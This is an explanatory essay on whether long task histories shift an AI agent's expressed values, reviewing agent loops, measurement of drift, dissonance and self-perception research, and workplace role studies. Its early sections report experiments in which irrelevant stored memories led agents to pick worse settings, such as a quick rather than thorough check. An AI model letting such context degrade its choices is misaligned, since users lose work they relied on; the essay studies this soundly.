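# Do long task histories change the values an AI agent expresses, as circumstances change human attitudes?

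## What does it mean for an agent's values to shift during a task?

An AI agent is a large language model, a program that continues text one small piece at a time, connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Agents now do jobs that take hundreds of steps, and the model's input includes a record of those steps throughout the job. Social psychologists have argued since the 1950s that people's attitudes tend to shift to match what they have done and the position they occupy. Similarly, after four hundred steps of cutting corners or having its work sent back, an agent might answer questions about what matters differently than it did at the start. Whether this happens, and whether theories about people help predict it, depends first on what counts as a shift in an agent's values.

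### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The software around the model assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request to run a tool, in this case a command that prints the README. The software runs the command, appends the tool request and the file's contents to the prompt, and runs the model again on the whole prompt. This repeats until the model produces a final message. One user message can set off hundreds of rounds, and the software adds the user's next message after all of them.

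Codex sends the entire history in every round instead of relying on the server to store earlier rounds, so each prompt contains the previous one with new material at the end. The model's context is all the text available to it in a given round, and the context window is the limit on its size. The task history is the part of the context that records instructions, the agent's own actions, tool results and feedback.

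An agent's weights, the billions of learned numbers that turn input into output, stay the same during a task. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers release updated models, but conversations with users do not alter the one in use. Praising a chatbot for a good answer, for example, has no effect on its weights, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Some researchers are working on continual learning, in which the weights would update during use, but Oxford AIGI reports that it had not reached frontier models by January 2026.

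A task can therefore shift an agent's values within a session only through text. Chance or a provider changing the model version without notice can also change an answer, but neither is an effect of the task. A bad day at work slightly changes a person's brain, whereas an agent at step four hundred has the same weights it had at step one and a much longer input. Removing the history therefore removes the shift. Unlike psychologists studying people, experimenters can save the history at step four hundred, ask the model a question a hundred times from that point, then remove a single message and ask again.

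### What outlasts a session

In practice, agents seldom lose their history so completely. When a Codex conversation grows too long for the context window, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction. In an early version, the replacement was a written summary that people could check for a change of tone. The current version includes an encrypted item that outsiders cannot read. Many agents also write notes for later sessions. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, Hall and Nguyen, 2026) found in a simulated workplace that such notes can pass on an attitude along with practical advice.

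A shift can also come from stored memories about the user, which *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested in a controlled experiment. In each of 105 scenarios, an agent chose settings for a professional task. Each scenario ran with no memories, with neutral ones, and with ones that displayed a trait such as impatience or thrift. The memories were facts about the user's private life that were irrelevant to the task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent must decide whether to run a "quick" or a "comprehensive" check before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, the share of critical settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with memories that displayed a trait.

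Those figures describe a worst case, because Dabas and colleagues refined the scenarios over several rounds to make the effect as large as possible. Part of the effect also came from words shared by the memories and the settings. When they shuffled the memories so that no words overlapped, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of the effect and GPT-5.4 only 41%. The memories were also about the user, so a model may just have been applying what looked like the user's wishes. Still, the experiment shows that a few lines of text from elsewhere can change what an agent does in an unrelated task, though it doesn't show whether a record of the agent's own work can do the same.

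### Values, personas and role-play

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing, such as a union, a manager or a rule. A value is a broader standard, such as fairness or thoroughness, that bears on many attitudes. Psychologists infer both from what people say and do, and the evidence for models is similar. A model's expressed values are those it states in its answers or shows by its choices, whether or not it has any inner conviction.

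A persona is a consistent character expressed in a model's outputs. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model first learns to continue text by characters of every kind, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. On their account, the model is roughly like an author and the Assistant is its character, and the values belong to the character. A conversation can then shift the outputs away from the Assistant without changing the model's weights. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that emotional conversations do this.

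Role-play is narrower. The model answers as the character that its prompt or history describes, but only within that role. A model cast as an exploited clerk may express an exploited clerk's opinions, then drop them once a question makes clear that the scene is over. Separate tests are needed to distinguish this from a shift that persists outside the role, such as keeping the text fixed and changing only its apparent author.

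Drift is a systematic change in the values an agent expresses between an empty or early context and a later one, beyond random variation between samples. The definition includes role-play, more durable changes, and plain context effects, in which earlier text changes the answer no matter who wrote it.

### Drift as a change in probabilities

A language model does not have one answer to a question. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the software draws one of them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a shift in these terms. With *y* for the answer, *x* for the question, ∅ for an empty context and *c* for the accumulated one, it is the change

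$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(y \mid x, c)$$

and the same expression with an action *a* in place of *y* covers behaviour. When *c* is a task history, this is drift during a task.

In an invented example, a model is asked whether a coding agent should put speed or thorough checking first when the two conflict. With an empty context, it answers "speed" in 30 of 100 runs. With the history of a long, rushed job in its context, it answers "speed" in 55 of 100. The estimated drift is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

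Measured drift also depends on the starting point. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) measures drift in simulated societies of personas with assigned values, comparing each persona's position in its first two conversations with its position over the complete history. By the stricter of two criteria, 1.9% of personas drifted when GPT-4o produced them and 6.4% when Gemma-4-E4B did. These low rates exclude any change that sets in during the first two conversations, because it is already part of the baseline. The complete history also includes those early conversations, which makes the two measured positions more similar.

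### Three ways to measure it

Most experiments measure values with agreement scales, forced choices or actions. On an agreement scale, the model rates how far it agrees with a statement, from 1 to 7 or from 0 to 100. This detects small shifts, but an average can hide how the answers are distributed. A mean of 4 on the 7-point scale may come from a model that always answers 4, or from one that splits evenly between 1 and 7. A forced choice between two statements is easier to interpret but less sensitive. If the probability of choosing the first statement falls from 95% to 60%, it is still the most likely answer.

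Actions, such as which tool an agent calls or which setting it picks, come closest to what matters in use, but they are also the hardest to trace back to a value, since an agent may choose a restaurant or a database setting for many reasons. Geng and colleagues used all three kinds of measure and had a second model judge which stance each action implied. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated positions and 40.0% of its actions, while GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its actions. An experiment that relies on a questionnaire alone could therefore miss a change in actions, or find a change in stated positions that doesn't carry over to actions.

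### Why one before-and-after difference is not enough

If the experimenter in the invented case asks only once before the job and once after it, the two answers will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) even if the probability of "speed" stays at 0.3 throughout. A percentage of changed answers therefore means little unless it is compared with how often the same model changes its answers to the same questions with no task in between.

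Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes test-retest reliability, which is agreement between repeated answers to the same question, from parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between answers to differently worded versions of it. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model samples its output, to zero does not make testing the first unnecessary, because tiny numerical differences in the computation can still change the output. Nor does it make answers more consistent across different wordings.

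A measured shift in a model's values can depend on how the questions are worded. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' scores on the Political Compass, a 62-item political questionnaire, across languages. With the official wording, one of GPT-3.5's shifts on the economic axis was +2.125. After machine translation of the questionnaire into German and back, it was −0.031. The broader pattern across languages survived, but that one shift was an artifact of phrasing. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) makes consistency under rewording a condition for drawing any conclusion about a model's values. That seems right, and the condition applies at least as strongly to conclusions about changes in those values.

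Other studies found more stable answers. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three frontier models made forced choices in clinical cases. About 3% of their decisions flipped when the same case was repeated and under 9% when it was reworded, but the rate rose sharply when the ethical content of the case was reversed. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found value profiles almost unchanged across questionnaire languages, with correlations of at least 0.954. GPT-3.5 may have been less stable because it is an old model, or because wording matters more in an abstract political statement than in a detailed case. Either way, a noise estimate from one model or questionnaire is of little use for another.

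A third check is whether the content of the history caused the change, since any long stretch of text might move the answers a little. Dabas and colleagues used neutral memories for comparison and counted only the excess over the neutral condition as drift. In the invented case, if an unhurried job of the same length also raised "speed" from 30 to 40 runs, the rush would account for 15 of the 25 points.

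### Cohen's d, for people and for models

Psychologists usually report the size of a shift as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the version for two independent groups:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}}$$

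The *M*s are the means, the *s*'s the standard deviations and the *n*s the group sizes. Dividing by the spread lets a reader compare a study that used a 7-point scale with one that used a 9-point scale. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary and notes that a *d* of 0.1 would matter a great deal if the outcome were suicide. (The *d* in the formulas of Geng and colleagues is something else, a raw difference in points.)

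*d* can mislead when the "group" is a set of repeated runs of one model, because it depends on how much those runs vary. Suppose a long history moves a model's average by 0.3 points on a 7-point scale and the runs have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then *d* is 0.6, a medium effect. If people answering the same questionnaire had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same shift would give a *d* of 0.2. In the simulated workplace of Imas and colleagues, for example, the shifts were roughly 2% to 5% of the scale, but *d* reached −0.6 in one model.

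*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) shows how little a model's answers can vary. Brousse and Radpour asked 108 people and the model Llama 3.3 70B to rate, from 1 to 5, the ability of people described in sentences containing "even" or "only". The model answered each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1. People's ratings of the "only" sentences varied and averaged 4.31, while the model gave a 5 every time. If the standard deviation is zero in both groups, *d* is undefined, and if it is just above zero, a trivial shift produces a very large *d*. Raising the temperature as far as 2 on a subset of the sentences barely changed the answers. Brousse and Radpour explain that a model's runs vary around a single fixed judgment, whereas people's ratings vary because people interpret the sentences differently. A *d* calculated from a model's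 runs therefore measures something different from a *d* calculated from people's ratings.

Running the model more often does not help. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that all runs of one model share the same weights, so treating them as separate participants inflates the effective sample size. A thousand runs measure that model's behaviour on that prompt very precisely but provide almost no information about other models. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) notes that when models take the place of people in published experiments, the effects are often larger than the human ones, and are sometimes significant where the original study found nothing. The narrow spread of the models' responses is probably part of the reason.

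One remedy is to divide by the human standard deviation instead. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for consumers, does this with a statistic called Glass's Δ, after finding that model answers varied less than human ones in every set-up it tried. Applied to drift, the method would turn the 0.6 above into 0.2. It needs human data on the same questions. It also assumes that a point on the scale means the same thing for a model as for a person, which Lin says researchers must test before comparing the two. Where nobody has tested this, it is safer to use the raw shift in scale points, alongside the variation across runs and rewordings.

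## When do people change their attitudes to fit what they have done?

Psychologists have two classic explanations of why people's attitudes shift to match their actions. Leon Festinger argued in 1957 that people feel discomfort when they act against their own views, and change the views to relieve it. Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that the shift doesn't require discomfort, because people often work out what they think by looking at what they have done. The two theories make many of the same predictions, so it is hard to tell which mechanism is at work. The difference matters for language models because an agent has a task history, but nobody knows whether it has anything like discomfort.

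### Festinger and the boring task

In Festinger's theory, a cognition is any piece of knowledge a person has, such as an opinion, a belief about the world or the awareness of having done something. Two cognitions are dissonant when one implies the opposite of the other. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes a man who speaks against animal cruelty while eating a steak. He could give up steak, but it's easier to decide that ethically farmed meat does animals no real harm.

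The amount of dissonance also depends on how good an excuse the person has. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treated it as a function of

$$\frac{D}{D+C}$$

where *D* is the sum of the dissonances involving a particular cognition and *C* is the sum of the consonances, the cognitions that fit with it. Suppose a woman has said something she doesn't believe, and the mismatch has a weight of 4. If her only excuse is a small payment with a weight of 1, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. If the payment is large and has a weight of 12, the ratio falls to 4/16, or 0.25. These numbers are invented, and Festinger and Carlsmith had no way of measuring the real ones, but the order is enough for a prediction. The more people receive for saying something they don't believe, the less they should come to believe it. An earlier researcher, Kelman, had reasoned in 1953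 that a larger reward should change opinions more.

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of 12 spools, and another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended that the study was about how expectations affect performance, and that the assistant who usually told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were could not come in. He offered the student either $1 or $20 (over $200 in today's money) to stand in and to be on call in future. The student then told a waiting young woman, who secretly worked for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. The control group skipped this step. An interviewer who did not know which group each student was in then asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

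The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 in the $20 group and 1.35 in the $1 group. The $1 group differed significantly from both other groups. The difference between the two paid groups has a Cohen's *d* of about 0.7, but with only 20 students in each, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 1.3. The groups barely differed in how much they thought they had learned, which Festinger and Carlsmith asked about because it had nothing to do with the lie.

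Extra effort by the $1 students does not explain the result. Janis and King had found in the 1950s that people moved further towards an opposing view after improvising a speech for it than after hearing the speech or reading out a prepared one. They thought the speakers had persuaded themselves by coming up with new arguments, and the $1 students might have done the same if they had tried harder than the $20 students. But Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who didn't know how much each student had been paid scored the recordings for content and persuasiveness. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every measure.

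Selection is harder to rule out, because Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of 11 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some had become suspicious, three had refused the job, and two had told the woman that the tasks were boring. Students who refuse to praise a dull task may also be the least likely to change their minds about it. Since the $1 group lost more students, these exclusions could account for part of the gap.

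### Bem and the outside observer

Bem's self-perception theory (1967, 1972) holds that people learn about their own attitudes partly in the way they learn about other people's, from behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurred. For example, to find out whether a colleague likes brown bread, someone might watch what she eats and consider whether she had any alternative. When people's internal cues are weak or ambiguous, they are in much the same position as an outside observer.

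This explains the result of the boring-task experiment without assuming that the students felt any discomfort. A student who is paid $20 to praise the tasks has an obvious reason to do it, so his words are little evidence of what he thinks. If he is paid only $1, the money explains much less, and he may conclude that he must have liked the tasks somewhat.

Bem tested this on observers who had not done the tasks themselves. In his 1967 paper, 75 students heard a recorded description of the tasks and judged how much a participant named Bob had enjoyed them. Some also learned that Bob had accepted either $1 or $20, and heard the same recording of him telling the woman how much fun the tasks had been. The observers' average estimates were −1.56 for the control version, 0.52 for $1 and −1.96 for $20. The $1 estimate was again well above the others, although the observers had not told a lie and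 had no reason to feel uncomfortable about one.

Critics replied that the observers lacked information that the real participants had, such as a student's knowledge that he was bored after an hour of turning pegs. In 1968, Jones and colleagues found that observers who knew a participant's original attitude no longer reproduced the pattern. Bem answered, in a 1970 experiment with McConnell, that participants themselves lose track of their original attitudes. When asked after writing an essay what they had thought before it, they tended to report their current view. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that the results also depend on what observers pay attention to. Observers who concentrated on the person explained the behaviour by intrinsic motivation, and those who concentrated on the situation by extrinsic motivation.

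The observer studies show that people can infer the pattern from publicly available facts, but they cannot show that the students in the 1959 experiment made that inference about themselves, since two different processes can lead to the same ratings. The same problem arises when a language model reproduces the result of a dissonance experiment, because its training text contains many explanations of other people's behaviour.

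### Separating discomfort from inference

Unlike self-perception theory, dissonance theory involves an unpleasant state of tension. Zanna and Cooper (1974) tried to isolate this tension by giving people something else to blame for it. Their experiment used induced compliance, in which people are led to argue or act against their own view and then report their attitude. Students took a pill, supposedly for a memory study, and wrote in favour of banning inflammatory speakers from campus. The pill was inactive, but the experimenters told some students that it would make them tense, some that it would relax them and others that it would have no effect. They also stressed to half the students that they were free to refuse.

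If tension drives the change, a student who attributes her tension to the pill has no reason to revise her opinion, and one who feels tense despite a supposedly relaxing pill should revise hers more than usual. On Bem's account, the pill should make no difference. The results for students who felt free to refuse matched dissonance theory. Their average support for the ban, on a 31-point scale, was 3.4 with the "tense" pill, 9.1 with the "no effect" pill and 13.4 with the "relaxing" pill. Students who had little choice did not change their attitudes, whatever they were told about the pill. Both theories predict this, as Wikipedia's *Self perception theory* notes. A student ordered to write the essay has less inconsistency to resolve, and her essay is poor evidence of her opinion.

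Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) then proposed that both theories are right, but about different cases. On a given issue, people have a range of positions they would accept, around the one they like best, and a range they would reject. If a moderately liberal student writes in favour of a position somewhat more liberal than her own but still acceptable to her, the essay doesn't conflict with her views, and she may infer that she is more liberal than she had thought. If she writes in favour of a position she rejects, the conflict causes dissonance. In the experiment, some of the students who had freely chosen to write could blame any tension on the small booth they sat in. This removed the attitude change among students who had defended a position they rejected, but had no effect on those who had defended one they could accept.

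The evidence for this compromise is thin, though textbooks often present it as settling the dispute. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) tabulated the sample sizes of 104 induced-compliance experiments. The pill study had ten people per condition and the booth study eight. With eight people in each of two groups, an experiment has a good chance of detecting a difference only if *d* is around 1.5 or more, about twice the gap between the $1 and $20 groups. The two theories are also vague enough that each can explain much of the other's evidence if researchers revise what counts as an inconsistency or what a person notices about her own behaviour.

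### Can attitudes change without memory of the act?

Lieberman and colleagues (2001) concluded that attitudes can shift to fit behaviour automatically, without conscious recollection of the behaviour. Dissonance seems to require that a person keep the conflicting thoughts in mind, at least for a while, so they tested people with amnesia, who could not form lasting memories of recent events. They used a different design called free choice, in which participants ranked a set of art prints, chose between pairs of them, and later ranked them all again. In such studies, people usually rank the option they chose higher the second time and the one they rejected lower. The amnesic patients did so to about the same extent as people with normal memory, despite remembering little about what they had chosen.

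The free-choice design has a statistical flaw, however. Chen and Risen (2008), in *Is choice a reliable predictor of choice?*, argued that choices reflect preferences as well as affecting them, and that the usual method cannot separate the two. Suppose each person truly prefers one of two prints by two places, with half the people preferring each, but a noisy first ranking puts the prints level. If 90% of people then choose the print they truly prefer, the chosen print will rank an average of 1.6 places above the other in the second ranking (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2). This looks like an attitude change of 1.6 places, but nobody's attitude has changed, because the choices reflect preferences that the first ranking missed.

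In 2010, the same two researchers proved this formally and tested it by having some participants choose only after both rankings. The items they later chose had still risen between the first ranking and the second, so the choice could not have caused the rise.

The published amnesia result is therefore unreliable, because the same artifact would appear in both patients and healthy people. There is better evidence that free choice changes preferences. A meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues (2021), restricted to experiments that control for the artifact, found that choosing had an effect of about *d* = 0.4. But Chammat and colleagues (2017), who also corrected for the artifact, found that preferences shifted only for items people correctly remembered choosing or rejecting, and that amnesic patients showed no shift for items they had forgotten. On present evidence, a choice that someone has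 completely forgotten probably does not change what they like.

### The 39-laboratory replication

By the 1980s, researchers had mostly stopped varying how much people were paid and instead varied whether they felt free to refuse. This became the standard test of dissonance theory. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran it on a larger scale than anyone had before, recruiting 4,898 people across 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Reviewers approved the design and main analyses before data collection began.

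Vaidis and colleagues modelled their study on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, in which students wrote in favour of an alcohol ban on campus. That experiment had ten people per condition and found an effect of *d* = 2.40, which is implausibly large. Two later meta-analyses of induced compliance found effects of 0.81 and 0.51. Vaidis and colleagues assumed that the effect of choice would be only 0.20 when they calculated their sample size.

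In nearly all the laboratories, students first gave their opinion on a rise in tuition fees in a survey at least a week before the main session. (Two laboratories used another unpopular policy, such as classes at 6 a.m.) At the session, they read that the university was considering a rise and that a committee was collecting arguments. A computer then assigned each student to one of three conditions:

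- **High choice, counter-attitudinal essay.** The experimenter reminded students that taking part was voluntary and asked whether they were willing. They signed a form confirming that they would get their payment or course credit either way, and then wrote arguments in favour of the rise.
- **Low choice, counter-attitudinal essay.** The experimenter told students to begin, and they wrote arguments for the same side.
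- **High choice, neutral essay.** Students had the same freedom to refuse as in the first condition, but suggested other topics for future committees to look into.

Students had up to five minutes to write, then immediately rated their attitude. The main analysis covered 3,822 students from 38 laboratories. Most of those excluded were leaving the university or had guessed the study's purpose. The average ratings were as follows.

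| | High choice, fee essay | Low choice, fee essay | High choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy after writing (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

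The first row shows that the manipulation worked, since students with a choice felt considerably freer to decline (*d* = 0.77). But it had no detectable effect on their attitudes (*d* = −0.03 between high and low choice, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The interval is narrow enough to rule out even a quarter of the small effect that Vaidis and colleagues had planned for.

Arguing for the policy in an essay did increase students' support for it, compared with writing about something else (*d* = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34). The difference was 0.31 when measured as change since the earlier survey. Both results changed little when Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had refused to write or had argued the wrong side, and they did not differ significantly between laboratories.

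Writing in favor of the rise shifted attitudes by only about half a point on the nine-point scale. Students who did so moved up by a full point, but those who wrote the neutral essay also moved up by half a point, perhaps because many had started at the bottom of the scale and could only go up. On average, the students who wrote in favor of the rise still firmly opposed it, at 2.6.

### Did discomfort cause the change?

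Students who argued for the policy reported more discomfort (*d* = 0.22) and more inner conflict (*d* = 0.58) than those who wrote the neutral essay, so the first part of Festinger's mechanism seems to be present. The second part is that people change their attitudes to relieve this feeling. If so, statistically adjusting for the feeling should shrink the difference in attitude between the two groups. Vaidis and colleagues found that the difference grew instead, from 0.46 points to 0.51 after adjusting for discomfort and to 0.63 after adjusting for conflict. Among high-choice students who wrote for the policy, those who felt worse were *less* favourable to it afterwards.

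This doesn't refute the mechanism, because students reported their feelings only after reporting their attitude, and by then a student who had changed her mind might have remembered the writing as less unpleasant. Strong opponents of the policy may also have both disliked the task more and changed their attitudes less. Vaidis and colleagues did not design the study to settle the question, and they treat these analyses as exploratory. But it was the largest study so far that could have shown that discomfort drives attitude change, and its data are evidence against this.

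### The dispute over choice

In one of several commentaries in the same journal, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones objected that the low-choice students had not really lacked choice. Their average choice rating of 4.44 was close to the midpoint of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. In the replication team's reply, Sleegers and colleagues checked 61 earlier experiments that had reported such ratings. Low-choice participants had felt even freer in nine of them, yet the original researchers interpreted all nine as support for dissonance theory.

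Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, instead of by assigned condition. They found that students who wrote against their own view shifted towards the essay's position only if they reported high freedom of choice. Sleegers and colleagues answer that this is a correlation. A student who hates the idea of higher fees may both feel pushed into writing the essay and keep their view, without either causing the other. Students also rated their freedom after giving their attitude, so a changed attitude could have influenced the rating.

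These two objections are hard to reconcile. The first works best if dissonance switches on once freedom passes some threshold, and both groups had passed it. The reanalysis treats the effect of freedom as gradual, in which case a two-point gap between the groups on the scale should have produced some difference in attitude. Dissonance researchers have never agreed which account of freedom's effect is right, so either result can be made consistent with the theory.

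The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that students might have blamed their tension on the pandemic, that the essays were too long, or that an unrelated task at the start had made the issue seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that blaming tension on the pandemic should also have removed the effect of the essay, but that effect remained. People in everyday life have nearly always just been doing something unrelated, so if a few minutes of an unrelated task were enough to prevent dissonance, it would hardly ever occur outside a laboratory.

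The reply is most persuasive about the older evidence, 104 experiments that had an average of 17 people per condition and were not preregistered. With 17 people in each of two groups, a difference is statistically significant only if it reaches a *d* of about 0.7. If journals mostly published significant results, the published effects would be large even if the true effect were tiny or zero. That would explain how a meta-analysis could report a *d* of 0.81 and a study of thousands could find no effect.

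Researchers are still analysing data from the same 3,822 people. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a registered analysis, tests whether the effects depend on how individualistic a person or country is. Buttlar and colleagues, whose chapter Vaidis helped to revise, recommend moving to other designs. One is induced hypocrisy, which confronts people with the gap between what they recommend and what they do. Another uses the "meat paradox" of people who love animals but eat meat, which has already passed a registered replication.

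### What is left of the two theories

The evidence still supports the simplest claim, that people who argue for a position they dislike come to dislike it slightly less. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science for *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said this tends to support the core hypothesis of dissonance theory. The finding also fits Festinger's original emphasis on inconsistency better than it fits later versions of the theory, which made free choice essential.

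However, even the original theory has some trouble explaining the result. An experimenter's instruction is a reason for having written the essay, so it belongs in *C* and should reduce dissonance. A mild instruction might add very little to *C*, but the students who received it felt markedly less free. The replication did not vary payment, so the evidence for the $1 and $20 result is still limited to 40 paid students and subject to the selection problem described above.

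Bem's self-perception theory depends on choice as much as dissonance theory does, so I think it's a mistake to treat the failure to find an effect of choice as support for Bem, as people sometimes do.

An essay written under orders is weak evidence of the writer's opinion, and an observer would discount it as readily as one written for $20. Self-perception theory therefore also predicts a larger shift in the high-choice group, but no such difference appeared. Vaidis and colleagues also object that Bem's theory involves no discomfort, while their students reported some. This objection is less damaging to the theory, since students could feel uncomfortable while writing and still infer their new attitude from the essay.

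The 1977 compromise also looks weaker. The students began at about 1.6 out of 9, so most were defending a position they clearly rejected. Dissonance is supposed to explain attitude change in such cases, so free choice and discomfort should have mattered most here. The pill and booth experiments also depended on attitude change among people who felt free to refuse, and no large preregistered study has repeated either experiment.

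Self-persuasion, which Janis and King proposed in the 1950s, is the explanation that the replication weakens least. A student who spends five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees may find one or two of them convincing, whether or not she could have refused. Festinger and Carlsmith's recordings do not count against this, because both of the groups they compared had argued for the same thing, whereas in the replication only one group produced arguments for the policy. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule self-persuasion out.

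To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to hold the arguments fixed and vary only whether people believe they wrote them. If Festinger or Bem is right, people who believe they wrote the arguments should shift more, whereas there should be little difference if people are persuaded by the arguments' content. This is difficult to test with people, who generally remember what they just wrote, but straightforward with a language model. The students in the replication reported their attitudes as soon as they finished writing, so it doesn't show how long the half-point shift lasts. It also doesn't show whether acting in a certain way for months or years would produce a larger shift.

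## Do roles and working conditions change what people value?

The students in the tuition-fee replication spent five minutes arguing for a policy they disliked. A job lasts for years and comes with its own arguments, rewards and colleagues, so studies of workers are a closer comparison for an agent hundreds of steps into a task. But workers aren't assigned to jobs at random. If supervisors think like managers, the job may have changed their views, or managers may have promoted workers who already agreed with management.

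### Foremen and union stewards

Seymour Lieberman's *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (1956) reduces this problem by measuring attitudes before anyone changed roles. In autumn 1951, 2,354 workers at a home-appliance company in the American Midwest filled in a questionnaire about the company and the union. Over the next year, 23 of them became foremen and 35 became union stewards, who take up other workers' complaints with management. Lieberman surveyed these 58 people again at the end of 1952, along with workers who had similar backgrounds and initial attitudes but kept their old jobs.

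Compared with workers whose roles had not changed, the new foremen had come to think better of the company and its senior managers, and to give ability more weight than seniority in promotions. The new stewards had become more favourable to the union and its officers, but their attitudes had changed less. Lieberman pointed out that a foreman leaves shop-floor work altogether and can expect to keep the post, while a steward serves a short term and spends most of the week at his old job.

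A recession then sent some of them back to their old roles. By 1954, eight of the 23 foremen were ordinary workers again and 12 were still foremen. Among the stewards, 14 had gone back and six remained. The foremen who kept their posts kept their new attitudes, while those who were demoted mostly returned to their 1951 views. The stewards had changed less in the first place, so their reversal was less clear.

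If the company had simply promoted men who were already becoming more pro-management, their attitudes should not have reverted when they stopped being foremen. But losing a promotion can make a man resent his employer, whatever role he holds, and the groups were tiny. Even if nine of the 12 remaining foremen and only two of the eight former ones had held some pro-management view, an exact test would give *p* = 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

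Lieberman offered two explanations for the shifts: foremen pick up the outlook of the other managers they spend their days with, and they need attitudes that fit what the job makes them do. The second explanation is close to the dissonance theory that Festinger published a year later. The factory data don't show how much each explanation contributed.

*Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) studied the same transition with better statistics, but measured personality traits instead of opinions. In two national datasets with three waves each, Li and colleagues matched employees who became supervisors with others who had been about as likely to become supervisors but did not. The new supervisors grew slightly more conscientious over time, and rising job demands accounted for part of this. Their emotional stability did not change significantly, although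 Li and colleagues had predicted that it would. Matching only corrects for differences that the surveys measured, so workers' unrecorded plans or ambitions could still explain some of the effect.

### Kohn and Schooler on self-directed work

Other researchers asked whether the daily content of a job matters, whatever its title. In *Occupational Experience and Psychological Functioning*, Kohn and Schooler (1973) identified twelve job conditions that were related to how men thought and felt, both on and off the job. Three of these conditions determine most of what Kohn and Schooler called occupational self-direction: how complex the work is, how closely it is supervised and how routine it is. A man can't direct his own work if a supervisor watches every step or there is only one way to do the job.

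Men in self-directed jobs tended to have a self-directed orientation, an outlook that includes trust in other people, personal responsibility for moral standards, and little deference to authority for its own sake. The correlation could arise because the job encourages this outlook, or because independent-minded men look for such jobs and get them.

To separate these effects, Kohn and Schooler needed data from two points in time. Interviewers had spoken to 3,101 employed American men in 1964, and in 1974 they went back to a sample of those still under 65 and reached 687. If *V* is how self-directed a man's outlook is and *J* how self-directed his job is, a simplified version of their model has two equations:

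$$V_{74} = a\,V_{64} + b\,J_{74} + e_1$$

$$J_{74} = c\,J_{64} + d\,V_{74} + e_2$$

Here *b* is the job's effect on the man, *d* is the effect of his outlook on the job he holds, and the *e*'s stand for everything else. The 1964 job makes it possible to estimate *b*. Take men who had the same outlook in 1964 but different jobs. Suppose that for each extra point of self-direction in the 1964 job, the 1974 job is 0.5 points more self-directed and the 1974 outlook 0.1 points more so. If the old job can influence the new outlook only through the new job, then *b* is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The 1964 outlook plays the same part in estimating *d*. (The numbers are invented.)

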